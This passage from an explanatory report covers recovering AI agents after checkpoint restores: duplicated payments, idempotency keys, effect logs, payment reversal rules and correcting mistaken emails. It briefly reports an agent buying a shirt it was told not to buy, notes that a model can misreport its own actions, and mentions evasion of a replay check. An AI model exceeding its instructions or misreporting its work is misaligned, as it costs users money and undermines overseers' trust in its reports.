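A developer might try to prevent repeats by changing when the agent saves a checkpoint. The agent could pay and then save a checkpoint that includes the payment, or save the payment as done and then make it. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows (30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources such as cloud servers). They caused a failure between the action and the save, then let the framework resume from its latest checkpoint.

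| Order | State after the failure | What the resumed agent does | Workflows that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act, then save | The bank has paid, but the checkpoint shows the payment as outstanding | Pays again | 90 of 96 |
| Save, then act | The checkpoint shows the payment as done, but the bank has not paid | Never pays | 93 of 96 |

The percentages are high because the researchers placed every failure in the gap, where real failures would seldom occur. The gap is unavoidable because the bank's records and the agent's checkpoint belong to different systems, and no single operation changes both. One must change first, and the order only determines whether a failure in between leads to a double payment or a missing one.

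The agent could instead save "about to pay" before the payment and "paid" after it. If it resumes and finds only the first note, it can ask the bank whether the payment went through. This helps, but Li proves that asking is not always enough. Suppose the agent's request times out at 10:11. The agent checks the account, finds no payment and sends the request again. But the first request was only slow, and it goes through at 10:13. The agent would have seen the same timeout and no payment in the account if the first request had been lost. An agent that always pays eventually when a request is lost will therefore pay twice if a request is slow enough.

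The agent can avoid a duplicate in two ways. If the bank guarantees that no request takes longer than, say, five minutes, the agent can wait that long before it checks. Otherwise it can retry with the original key, which is safe in both cases as long as the bank honours keys. In Li's tests of uninterrupted runs, six leading models caused a duplicate in 0.5 per cent of cases when the first request had gone through and only its confirmation was missing, and in 56 per cent when the request was still in progress.

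In the example run, the operator restores the 10:00 checkpoint, which is older than both the payment and any note about it, so the note is lost whether the agent wrote it before or after paying. Only a record outside the recovery boundary would survive. Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose such a record for irreversible actions, but their paper does not include a working version.

### Lost track of, or out of date

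A restored agent can also lose track of an earlier effect. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent replacing a cloud credential requests a new one and then fails before recording its identifier. After the rollback, it requests another and manages only that one. The first credential still works, but the agent has no record of it.

The spreadsheet in the example run could be duplicated in the same way. If the agent created it after 10:00, the restored conversation does not contain its address. The agent may then create a second spreadsheet if it repeats the task. If the operator later tells it to close public access, it may do so only for the second, leaving the first, with the details of 480 people, open to anyone who has the link from the original email.

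A restored agent can also have a record that is out of date, like the list in the first section that still named a former employee. Wu and colleagues found this in 198 of their 1,735 runs: 99 on LangGraph, 44 on Hermes and the 55 on E2B from the first section. One cause is wording whose meaning changes with time. They counted 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved states that depended on outside circumstances, most often "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). If a checkpoint from Monday contains the note "pay the invoices due today" and the operator restores it on Tuesday, the agent pays the wrong invoices. The researchers recommend saving the actual date, version or identifier instead.

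The agent's own actions have made some of its restored records wrong, even though little else is likely to have changed in twelve minutes. If it noted the company's bank balance before 10:00, the figure is now $4,800 too high, and the agent may plan further payments with money the company no longer has.

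## How is a restored system brought into line with what already happened?

After the restore, the agent's conversation ends at 10:00, but the bank, the mail service, the blog and the public repository still reflect everything the agent did in the next twelve minutes. Before the agent continues, the operator has to reconcile the two, which means comparing the restored state with what happened outside and deciding what to do about each difference. Otherwise, an agent with no record of a payment may well make it again.

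### The procedure

1. Pause the restored agent and stop every other copy of it, including the original sandbox if the restore started a new one.
2. List every external action since the checkpoint. The list comes from an effect log, a record of external effects that sits outside the recovery boundary so that a rollback cannot erase it.
3. Ask each outside service which of these actions it carried out. Also ask for everything else it did on the agent's account in that time, in case the log is incomplete.
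4. Mark an action as confirmed if the service carried it out, absent if the service did not and no longer can, and unknown in all other cases.
5. Settle each action according to the table below.
6. Read the log and query the services once more, since a slow request may have arrived in the meantime. If nothing has changed, let the agent resume.

| Status | The company wants the action | The company does not want it |
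|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Adopt it | Compensate for it or contain it |
| Absent | Let the agent do it | Do nothing |
| Unknown | Retry with the original key if the service honours keys. Otherwise wait, ask again, and escalate if the answer is still unclear | Wait, ask again, and escalate if the answer is still unclear. Do not retry |

Adopting an effect means adding it to the restored state as a fact. In the payment example, the operator or the software adds a note to the conversation that the bank has paid the invoice, with the amount and the bank's reference number. Escalating means giving the case, the log entry and the service's responses to a person who can investigate.

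Retrying with the original key is safe for a payment the company wants, but it would be a mistake for an unwanted email, because the retry would send the email if the first request had never arrived.

Stopping every copy of the agent matters because two resumed copies can each carry out the same action. In tests for *Resume Means Resume*, several processes resumed the same paused run at once, and in 36 of 40 test settings every process carried out the action that was waiting for approval. Two processes on separate machines duplicated the action in all 10 attempts. The paper's fix, a program called REMIT, makes each process claim the run in a shared database first, and in the tests only one succeeded.

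Revoking the cloud key and closing the spreadsheet need not wait for the procedure, since doing either of them twice causes no damage.

### The effect log

The software that runs the agent's tools should write the effect log, because a model can misreport or omit what it did. Before each call, the software records the intended action, its inputs and its idempotency key. After the call, it adds the outcome. If the process dies in between, the log holds an entry without an outcome, and the operator knows the action may or may not have taken effect.

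Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, measured how often a restore could land in such a gap by checking every point at which someone could cut one of 5,540 public logs of agent runs and continue from there. Of 317,296 points, 36,251 (11 per cent) fell between a request to a language model and its answer. Continuing from there is unsafe because the log does not show whether the request went through. At another 120,969 points (38 per cent), continuing was safe only if the software reused the recorded answer instead of asking the model again. The figures are good evidence that restores can easily land in the middle of a request, but weak evidence about payments, because repeating a call to a model usually costs only money and none of the 121 actual branches in the data crossed an outside effect.

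A service can make part or all of a change before it returns an error, so Nakajima's rules treat an action that reported failure as unsettled unless it had no contact with the outside world. In Li's simulation, when a service returned an error after it had acted, six leading models caused a duplicate in 8 per cent of cases and two weaker models in 47 per cent.

*Always-On Agents* recommends that each effect also link back to the records that justified it. In the example run, the operator could then look up every action that relied on the wrong price. The search would return the emails and the blog post but not the payment.

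### Keys that survive a rollback

A restored agent may not send its earlier key again, so the software should build the key from something that existed before the agent started, such as the invoice number, and attach it without involving the model. The payment's key might be "pay-invoice-2207". Li recommends a similar design, in which the software fixes one key per intended action and overrides any new key the model supplies on a retry.

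The key has to be specific enough to tell separate payments apart. If the company owes two instalments of $2,400 on one invoice, both payments would carry "pay-invoice-2207". The bank would treat the second as a repeat and not pay it, so each instalment needs its own key.

Agents use keys when services accept them. In Li's standard set-up, only 2 of the 11 kinds of action that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key. When Li changed the simulated services so that all 11 did, and left the agents unchanged, the agents attached a key in 98 per cent of runs with a fault, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 per cent.

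Services keep keys for a limited time. According to Stripe's *API v2 overview*, v1 of its interface recognises a repeated request for 24 hours and v2 for 30 days. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that if somebody reuses a v1 key after Stripe has deleted it, Stripe treats the key as new, so the charge goes through a second time. Elements' *Idempotent Requests* gives a limit of 72 hours, and Plane reserves the right to delete keys after 30 days. Any of these periods would be long enough for a restore at 10:12. For a restore to last week's checkpoint, the operator should compare the age of each logged action with the service's limit and treat any action older than the limit as if it had no key.

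When a request is retried after an error, Stripe's older interface returns a copy of its first response, even if that was a server error, so the repeated error adds no evidence about whether the charge exists. The newer interface tries to complete the failed work and returns an updated response. If a request arrives without a key, the newer interface generates a random one, which cannot match the key on an earlier request.

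### Asking a service that has no keys

Without keys, the operator has to search the service's records, for example for a payment of $4,800 to the supplier after 10:00. A match is strong evidence that the payment went through if the company rarely pays that amount. Finding no match is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the records may be out of date or the request may still be in transit.

Li found that when agents lost a confirmation and checked before repeating the action, they caused a duplicate in 0.8 per cent of cases if the service's records were always current and in 13.4 per cent if they lagged. After a fault, leading models duplicated fewer actions on services with no searchable record (13 per cent) than on those with an up-to-date record (28 per cent) or a lagging one (31 per cent). With nothing to check, the agents asked a human operator in 87 per cent of cases, whereas agents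 with a record tended to trust it. The simulated operator always knew the truth, which makes this result look better than it would with real operators, but an agent that has to ask is still safer than one that relies on an empty search.

Waiting before the search helps if requests cannot stay in transit for long. Li tested this with software that, before sending any repeat, waited and then checked whether the original request had gone through. In one test every slow request arrived after 90 seconds, and in another the delay varied between 40 seconds and 2 hours.

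| Method | Every action done exactly once, 90-second delay | Every action done exactly once, varying delay | Average time per task, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every action, attached by software | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

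If a service guarantees that requests arrive or fail within two minutes, waiting five minutes is enough, and in this test it worked better than keys. Few services publish such a limit. Without one, even waiting an hour left 16 per cent of tasks with a duplicate, so the operator has to escalate at some point. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer beneath agents, does not automatically repeat an action with an unknown outcome until reconciliation has supplied enough evidence. It also requires separate authorisation for any compensation.

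### The example run

Suppose the company kept an effect log, and the agent sent the 3,200 emails in 16 batches of 200. The mail service confirmed the first 15 batches, but the request for the last one timed out. At 10:14 the operator queries each service and gets the following.

| Logged action | Outcome in the log | What the service holds at 10:14 | Status | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the commit | Done | The commit | Confirmed | Contain |
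| Email batches 1 to 15 | Done | 3,000 sent emails | Confirmed | Send a correction |
| Email batch 16 | None | Nothing | Unknown | Wait and ask again |
| Publish the blog post | Done | The post | Confirmed | Correct it |
| Pay invoice 2207 | Done | A payment of $4,800 | Confirmed | Adopt |

The operator should not retry batch 16, even with its original key, because a retry could send the wrong price to 200 more people. The operator also can't safely assume that the batch failed, because the mail service's list of sent messages can be several minutes out of date. At 10:30 the operator checks the list again, finds 3,200 sent emails, and adds the last 200 customers to the correction. If the list had still shown 3,000, the operator would have had to contact the mail provider.

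The operator then adds a record of the payment to the agent's conversation, lowers the bank balance in its notes by $4,800, and replaces the old instruction to send the notice with one to send the correction. The agent can now resume without paying the supplier again.

### Reuse the result or open a new branch

An operator may overlook something, and a framework may restore an agent after a crash when no operator is present. ACRFence, designed by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, therefore checks each irreversible request from a restored agent. A second language model compares the request with the log, ignoring details that vary between runs, such as reference numbers, and focusing on those that show intent, such as the payee and the amount.

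If the restored agent asks to pay the supplier $4,800 for invoice 2207 in slightly different words, the software returns the bank's original confirmation and sends nothing. If the agent asks to pay a different supplier, the software blocks the request, shows the earlier entry, and requires someone to open a new branch, so that the change is deliberate. If the agent tries to reuse an approval, the software warns it beforehand that the approval has already been used.

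If the software's comparison mistakes a repeated payment for a different one, the software blocks the request and the operator loses some time. If it mistakes a new payment for an earlier one, the agent receives an old confirmation and the company misses a payment, which is harder to notice. The researchers, who did not build the rule, list misclassification and deliberate evasion as open problems.

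The log also has to record compensations, such as refunds. If the supplier refunds the $4,800 and the company then wants to pay again, the outdated confirmation would block a payment that is due. Cordon, the buffering system by Chen and colleagues, keeps enough evidence after a failure to distinguish completed, cancelled, pending and compensated effects.

Later projects implement parts of the rule. ProcessFork's *pf-effects 1.0.6*, an open-source package that cites ACRFence, sends every tool call through a log whose entries carry cryptographic codes that make tampering detectable. It runs the tool before writing the entry, so a crash in between leaves an effect with no entry. It also stores the inputs as a hash, a short code that changes whenever the wording does, so comparing hashes can find only exact repeats. Another package, *effectfence 0.1.6*, registers the action before the call and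 stores the result after it. If the call is repeated, it returns the stored result, or an error if the original is still running.

In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) replace the judging model with a formal check. In their example, an agent buying one laptop for a school gets the purchase approved, authorises a payment to one supplier, and then returns to an earlier checkpoint to compare another. The software keeps a record that the agent cannot change, which links each request to the action it refers to. A repeated request for approval therefore reuses the existing approval, and the software allows the restore only if the task can still finish without breaking the school's rules.

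The paper proves that the links are necessary, because two records with the same requests, actions and approvals can require opposite decisions if the links between them differ. Neither the tool's name nor the text of a request can supply a missing link. This is a good argument for assigning keys before the agent acts, instead of working out afterwards whether two requests meant the same thing. Computer-checked proofs and 19 tests support the method, but the check also requires a company to describe its tasks and rules correctly, and the proofs and tests do not show that a company would.

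### Durable execution and agent transactions

Durable execution is an older way to make programs survive crashes. An engine such as Temporal or Restate records the result of every completed step in a journal. After a crash, it reruns the program, using the recorded results instead of repeating completed steps, until it reaches an unfinished one. In *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, an article from Restate, van Dongen (2026) gives the example of a tool that calls a service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process crashes after the email, a framework that saves only between tools restarts the tool from the first step, whereas a durable engine continues with the database write.

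Returning recorded results works only if the program requests the same steps when it runs again, and Zheng, Yang and colleagues object that a language model may not. This is less of a problem after a crash, because the engine can also record the model's answers and return them, so the agent makes the same choices. It is more of a problem after an operator's rollback, because the operator goes back to get different answers from the model, and the results recorded for the old requests may not fit the new ones.

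Like a checkpoint, a durable engine records a step only after it has run, so if the process dies in between, the engine runs the payment step again. Automatic retries can make this worse. In Li's tests, software that silently repeated failed requests cut the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72 to 50 per cent. A framework may also repeat completed tasks in some situations but not others. *Resume Means Resume* found that LangGraph repeated them after a process was killed, but not when a run continued after a pause for human input.

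Agent transaction systems such as Cordon and Planarian mostly try to prevent the problem. Their tests measure prevention and speed, not how well either system would settle an unknown outcome. *Agent libOS* points out that such systems' guarantees are conditional. ExoFlow, for instance, guarantees that each step takes effect exactly once, but only if every step that reaches the outside world is idempotent or can be undone idempotently.

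Li's experiments give the most direct comparison of ways to recover. Without help, agents did everything exactly once in 72 per cent of runs with a fault. A hypothetical safeguard that could see every request still in transit raised this to 87 per cent, the most that any software on the agent's side could achieve with the services as they were. When every service accepted keys and software attached them, the figure was 99 per cent. The services were simulated, but the gap between 87 and 99 per cent is a strong reason to ask service providers to accept keys before investing in cleverer agents.

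### Why full restoration can be the wrong aim

Suppose the company keeps its accounts in a database on the sandbox's disk. The restore returns this database to 10:00 too, and the entry for the $4,800 payment disappears. The bank has still paid, so the restored books are wrong. Similarly, if a customer unsubscribed at 10:05, restoring the mailing list puts them back on it.

A rollback should therefore restore drafts, code and plans, because their old versions are still usable. It should leave accounts, unsubscribe requests, used approvals and the effect log as they are, because these describe events that have happened. If one of them contains a mistake, somebody should add a correcting entry.

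Nakajima makes a related distinction between reproducing an earlier state and claiming that the discarded events never happened. A restored log can reproduce the 10:00 state perfectly even when that claim is false. Testing the claim requires a list of what counts, such as delivered messages, charges and published records. The claim is false if the discarded part of the run contains an irreversible action that affects anything on the list. If the discarded part contains only actions that somebody can compensate for, the claim holds only once the compensation has succeeded, and only if the list leaves out what people saw or did in the meantime. In the example run, the emails alone make the claim false.

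### Effects that the log missed

An agent may bypass the log, such as by contacting a service directly from a shell command. The log may also record an action without marking it as external. Nakajima's software uses a fixed list of event types to identify outside requests, because names can mislead. An event called `round.requested`, for example, may not involve an outside service. The list would miss a new event type that does contact one, so the software reports every type it does not recognise for a person to check.

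Sometimes the log is correct but the service did more than the agent asked. If a network delivers the same request twice, the agent sees one success and the log holds one entry, but the customer is charged twice. The leading models in Li's tests caused a duplicate in 74 per cent of these cases, because they saw no error and so did not check. Only a key on the original request prevents this.

In the example run, the log contains the push but not the package, which the hosting service's pipeline published automatically. If somebody had made the spreadsheet public before 10:00, the log would not contain that either, and the only trace would be a link in the text of the emails.

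For this reason the operator should also check each service's own records against the log. A list of everything published since 10:00 would show the package, and a list of all active cloud credentials would show one that the agent created and lost track of. The comparison is easier if the agent has its own account with each service, because its actions are then separate from those of employees. Where a service offers no such list, the company may learn of a missed effect only when a customer or supplier complains.

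## Can a payment made by an agent be reversed?

Suppose the operator skips the reconciliation, and the restored agent pays the supplier a second $4,800 at 10:20. Whether the company can get the money back depends on the payment system the agent used, on the law and on the supplier. People use "reverse" for several different steps:

- The payer *cancels* a payment by stopping it before it goes through.
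- The payee *refunds* a payment by sending the money back in a new one.
- The payer *reverses* a payment by pulling the money back under the payment network's rules, without needing the payee's agreement.
- The payer *disputes* a payment by asking its own bank to take the money back, and the payee may contest this. On a card, the result is called a chargeback.
- The payer's bank *recalls* a payment by asking the payee's bank to return it, which that bank may refuse to do.

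A payment is *final* once the payment system's rules no longer let anyone take the money back unless the payee's side agrees. The payee may still have a legal duty to return it.

### The main payment systems

Until a seller captures a card payment, it can release the money that the authorisation set aside. After capture, the customer can ask the seller for a refund or dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card, within a deadline that depends on the card network and the reason for the dispute. The seller can contest the dispute with evidence. If an agent ordered something twice, for example, the seller may be able to show two separate orders with different reference numbers.

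American companies often pay suppliers and staff through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that moves payments between banks in batches. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, allows reversals only for duplicate payments, wrong recipients, wrong amounts, some wrong dates and some payments to departing employees. The reversal must reach the payee's bank within five banking days of the day the banks settle the original payment. Stockman Bank's *Reversals*, a guide for customers, adds that the company must send it within 24 hours of discovering the error. The company must notify the payee but does not need the payee's permission.

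A reversal can fail. The payee's bank has no obligation to process one and may return it if the account holds too little money, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). After the five days, the company's bank can still ask for the payment back for any reason. The payee's bank may refuse, but since April 2025 it has had to respond within ten banking days, according to a rules bulletin from CBOTS.

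A wire is an individual transfer between banks, which businesses use for large or urgent sums. In the United States, wires come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted. The sender can cancel a wire until the receiving bank accepts it. After that, the bank normally has to agree to the cancellation. Once the payee's bank has accepted the wire, cancellation is possible only for certain errors, such as a duplicate or a wrong payee.

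Instant payments leave almost no time to cancel. The Federal Reserve's FedNow, the bank-owned RTP network and the euro scheme SEPA Instant all deliver money within seconds, and the payment is then final. The payer's bank can ask for a return, but the payee usually has to agree.

A cryptocurrency transfer is final once confirmed on the blockchain, the shared ledger that records it. Stablecoins, tokens designed to hold a fixed value such as one dollar, are a partial exception. The law firm FBT Gibbons notes that many issuers can freeze or reverse transfers, but that most require a request from a government or law enforcement body.

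| Payment | Window | Whose consent | Usual residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, before capture | Until the seller takes the money | The seller's | A hold on the card that may take days to clear |
| Card, refund | Set by the seller | The seller's | A charge and a refund on the statement |
| Card, dispute | Depends on the network and the reason | The issuing bank's, and the seller may contest | A loss for the seller if it has already delivered |
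| ACH reversal | Five banking days after settlement | Not the payee's, but the payee's bank may decline | Extra entries in both sets of books, and any money the payee has already spent |
| Wire recall | Freely until acceptance, then only for certain errors | The receiving bank's, and often the payee's in practice | The whole sum if the payee refuses |
| Instant payment | None after delivery | Usually the payee's | The whole sum if the payee refuses |
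| Cryptocurrency | None after confirmation | The payee's | The whole sum, possibly held by someone the payer cannot identify |

### An agent that sent its whole balance

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger all of its tokens by mistake. It had its own cryptocurrency wallet and Twitter account. It often bought a few hundred dollars' worth of a token named after it and sent the tokens to people who asked for money.

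Its operator, Nik Pash (pashpashpash), explained the error in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. A tool call with a name longer than 200 characters made the agent's conversation impossible to load, so he started a new one and told the agent to read the old messages. By reading them, the agent picked up its habit of giving tokens away, but it did not learn that its wallet already held about 52 million tokens, a gift from the token's creator. When someone asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 of tokens, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for its purchase and sent everything.

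The cause resembles the one in the example run, although Pash did not restore a checkpoint, because the wallet's balance was recorded only in the conversation the agent had lost. This explanation comes mainly from Pash himself. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* attributes the transfer to a coding error and reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent 1,000 times as many.

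Estimates of the loss also vary. Pash puts it at about $450,000, and the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, at $441,000. Finance Magnates gives roughly $250,000 and reports that the recipient could sell the tokens for only about $40,000 because there were few buyers. Nobody could reverse the transfer. By the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000 again, but only because publicity increased trading in the token, which earned the agent fees.

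### Money sent by mistake

Courts can order a payee to return money even if the payment system cannot reverse the transfer. A well-known American case began in August 2020, when Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2022), the bank meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but wired them more than $900 million of its own money, repaying the entire outstanding principal before it was due.

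Citibank began sending recall notices the next day, according to the law firm Herrick. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but a group of fund managers refused to return more than $500 million, according to Choate (2022), another law firm. Citibank sued because the notices could not force them to return the money.

The managers relied on an exception called discharge for value. People who receive money by mistake usually have to return it, but a creditor can sometimes keep it if he was owed the money. In February 2021 the Southern District of New York (2021) ruled for the managers. The deciding question was whether the lenders had constructive notice of the mistake, meaning that they should have known about it, when the money arrived. The judge found that they had believed in good faith that Revlon was repaying its loan early. Under this test, a recall notice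 sent the next day came too late.

The Second Circuit overturned that ruling in *Citibank v. Brigade* in September 2022, 25 months after the payment. It held that the exception does not protect a recipient who has seen enough warning signs to make a reasonable person ask questions. One such sign was that nobody had announced a repayment in advance, as SDNY Blog explains. The court also held that the exception applies only if the debt is already due, as it was in the earlier New York case the managers relied on.

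### The $4,800 and its duplicate

Suppose the agent made both payments by ACH, and the banks settle the duplicate on a Monday. ACH rules allow a company to reverse a duplicate, and the reversal must reach the supplier's bank by the following Monday if there are no bank holidays. The supplier doesn't have to agree. If the supplier's account holds enough money, the company gets the $4,800 back, and only a few extra entries remain in both companies' books. If the supplier has already spent the money, the reversal may fail, in which case the company has to ask for a refund.

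The case is less clear if the agent split the second payment into two instalments of $2,400. Neither instalment matches the first payment, so the company's bank may question whether they are duplicates.

If the agent paid both times in a dollar stablecoin, the second transfer is probably final before anyone notices it. The company then has to ask the supplier to return the money. The company probably has a legal right to get it back, because it owed the supplier $4,800 only once, and a second payment for the same invoice should have made the supplier suspicious. The supplier would have a better argument for keeping the money if another invoice for $4,800 were already due. But a lawsuit could cost more than the payment, and if the agent had sent the money to a stranger's wallet, the company might not know whom to sue.

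The first payment is harder to reverse than the duplicate, even by ACH. It paid the right supplier the right amount on the right date, so the rules do not permit a reversal, even if the agent's conversation is rolled back. An operator who tells the agent to undo everything since 10:00 might cause it to send an improper reversal. The supplier's bank could return the reversal within two banking days, and Nacha could take action against the company.

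### Who bears the loss?

If the money does not come back, someone other than the agent has to bear the loss. US law doesn't allow anyone to hold an agent legally responsible, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

When an agent makes an unauthorised payment, the company usually bears the loss rather than its bank. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal briefing, explains that under Article 4A a company and its bank can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the company, even if nobody authorised it. An agent with the company's own credentials would normally pass the procedure.

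American consumers have stronger protection against theft, but it may not cover an agent's mistakes. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts, covers transfers that someone else makes without the consumer's authority. The Mondaq briefing argues that a consumer who gives an agent access has authorised its payments, even when the agent exceeds its instructions. FBT Gibbons reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, using the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. It adds that no regulator has yet addressed this gap.

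Credit card customers have more protection, because Regulation Z, the rule for credit cards, lets them dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice the seller then bears the loss. Retailers can try to shift that loss back to the customer through their terms. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that Target treats anything its Gemini-powered shopping agent buys as authorised by the customer, although the usual return policy still applies.

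A user can also make a claim against the company that provides the agent, but according to the Mondaq briefing, the law does not settle what happens if an agent exceeds its authority. The user would also need evidence. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction. The AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep records of their actions, but would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

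### Payment schemes for agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an attempt to create such a chain. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has approved. The process in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* works as follows if the user is not present for the purchase:

1. The user approves a set of limits, such as what the agent may buy.
2. The agent chooses a purchase and signs a mandate for it and another for the payment.
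3. The merchant and the payment companies check both against the user's limits.
4. They return signed receipts.

In a dispute, AP2's mandates and receipts show what the user approved and what each party saw, but the protocol does not specify how to resolve the dispute. An earlier version gave the example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red. If the user approved the purchase, the signed record shows the blue shoes. If the agent bought them on its own, the evidence is the mismatch between the purchase and the limits the user set. That version left each payment network to decide who pays.

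This evidence may be less helpful for a duplicate purchase, because both purchases can fit the limits. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing an advance approval unless the merchant or payment company has rejected the earlier attempt. But a restored agent may have no record of that attempt, so the rule reliably prevents a duplicate only if another party also checks for earlier use.

Visa added rules for agents in April 2026. According to the Mondaq briefing, providers must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions and keep records. TinyFish, an agent company, reports that cardholders must also acknowledge responsibility for their agents' actions, and that neither Visa's nor Mastercard's public dispute guides have a category for agent errors. FBT Gibbons found no mention of agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules, although Mastercard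 has products for agent payments.

American Express announced in April 2026 that it would cover charges caused by an agent's error, along with other reasonable costs. The terms in its *The next generation of commerce* limit this to US cards and registered agents that have sent the company the customer's approved request. The customer must first try to return the purchase, and the company may refuse a claim if the request was subjective, such as one for the "best" product. A duplicate order would probably qualify, because the customer approved only one. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* names American Express as the only credit card provider with such protection, but the company describes it as a future service and may still change the terms.

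Coinbase's x402, which lets an agent pay a website in stablecoins, gives neither party a right to a reversal or chargeback, according to FBT Gibbons. *ADRP* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, proposes a dispute process for agent payments. An arbitrator would decide whether money held in escrow, meaning by a third party, goes to the seller, back to the buyer or partly to each. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it has no official standing.

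## What can be done about a message sent in error?

Payment networks have rules for taking money back, but email has no equivalent, so the company in the example run cannot simply withdraw the 3,200 notices with the wrong price.

### Why the sender loses control

The company's mail service passes each email to the recipient's mail server. The message may go through several relays, which are servers that pass mail between networks, according to IETF's *SMTP* (2025), a draft revision of the standard for sending email. The recipient's server stores the message in a mailbox, and the recipient's phone and laptop usually download copies. The phone may also show the subject and first line in a notification, so somebody can read the wrong price without opening the email. Recipients can then forward the message, print it or take a screenshot. The company can't control any of these copies.

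### Recall and "undo send"

Outlook's recall feature works mainly inside one organisation. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) explains that when the sender selects a message to recall, Outlook sends a recall request as a second message to the same recipients. Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service, intercepts the request, deletes the original from each mailbox and discards the request. The email then disappears from the recipients' devices when they next connect.

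Microsoft puts the average success rate of message recall in Outlook at over 90 per cent, compared with 40 or 50 per cent (it gives both figures) for an older version that needed Outlook to be open on the recipient's computer. The new figure comes from use by Microsoft's own employees, and a recall counts as successful if the software deleted the message, even if someone had already read it. At a 90 per cent success rate, recalling an email sent to 3,200 employees would leave about 320 copies. Recall also does not delete copies that a recipient forwarded by hand, and messages in a mailbox under a legal hold remain available to lawyers.

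Microsoft's help page for users says that recall works only on unopened messages, but its 2023 announcement says that it also works on opened ones unless an administrator turns this off. The announcement is probably right, because Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) introduced an optional notice for people whose opened messages are recalled. The same update set a default age limit of 365 days.

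Until this year, senders could recall messages only within their own organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced an extension to other organisations that use the service, due to be fully rolled out by early September. The feature is off until the receiving organisation turns it on and lists the senders it trusts. This is understandable, since it lets an outsider delete mail from employees' mailboxes. Recall could now help a company that often writes to the same few partners, but few customers' employers are likely to list a shop or software supplier as a trusted sender. For messages to Gmail or other services outside Microsoft 365, the sender can do nothing, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026).

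Gmail's "undo send" works by delaying the message, and it cannot recall one that has already been sent. The delay is 5 seconds by default and 30 at most, according to *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (Levine, 2023). Outlook.com offers the same feature with the same maximum.

Chat services give senders more time because one company runs the whole system and can delete a message from everyone's conversation. WhatsApp's limit is two days and 12 hours, according to *WhatsApp now lets you delete messages two days after sending them* (Tom's Guide, 2022). A text message normally can't be recalled.

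| Message | What the sender can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Email from Gmail or Outlook.com | Cancel within 30 seconds at most | The whole message after that |
| Email within an organisation on Exchange Online | Recall it, by default for up to 365 days | Forwarded copies, copies under legal hold, what people have read |
| Email to another organisation on Exchange Online | Recall it if that organisation has listed the sender | The whole message if it has not |
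| WhatsApp message | Delete it for everyone for two days and 12 hours | A note that the sender deleted a message, and what people have read |
| Text message | Usually nothing | The whole message |
| Push notification from an app | Sometimes replace or remove it | What people have seen |

### How to run a correction

For most messages to outsiders, a correction is the only remedy. It usually involves the following steps:

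1. *Stop whatever is still going out.* This includes later batches and any automatic reminder that repeats the wrong price.
2. *Fix what the message points to.* The text of a delivered email is fixed, but the pages behind its links are not. The company can close the spreadsheet, and it can put the right price on any page of its own that the email links to.
3. *Establish who received the message.* The list should come from the mail service's delivery records. The restored mailing list may differ from the one the agent used.
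4. *Decide whom to write to.* If the mistake could affect any recipient, the correction should go to all of them. Records of who has opened an email are unreliable, because some mail programs load the hidden tracking image without the recipient reading anything, and others block it.
5. *Write the correction.* It should say what was wrong, what is right and what the recipient needs to do.
6. *Have a second person check it, then send it the same way as the original.* An agent that got the price wrong once may do so again.

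Suppose the right price in the example run is $98 and the agent wrote $89. The correction could read:

> **Correction: the price is $98, not $89**
>
> Our email this morning gave the wrong price. The correct price is $98. If you have not ordered, you don't need to do anything. If you ordered at $89 before 6 p.m. today, you will pay $89.

The subject line contains the correction because many people will read only that. The body should not repeat the link to the spreadsheet or describe its contents, because that could lead readers to look for copies. The 480 people whose details were in the spreadsheet may be legally entitled to a separate notice.

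### The false missile alert in Hawaii

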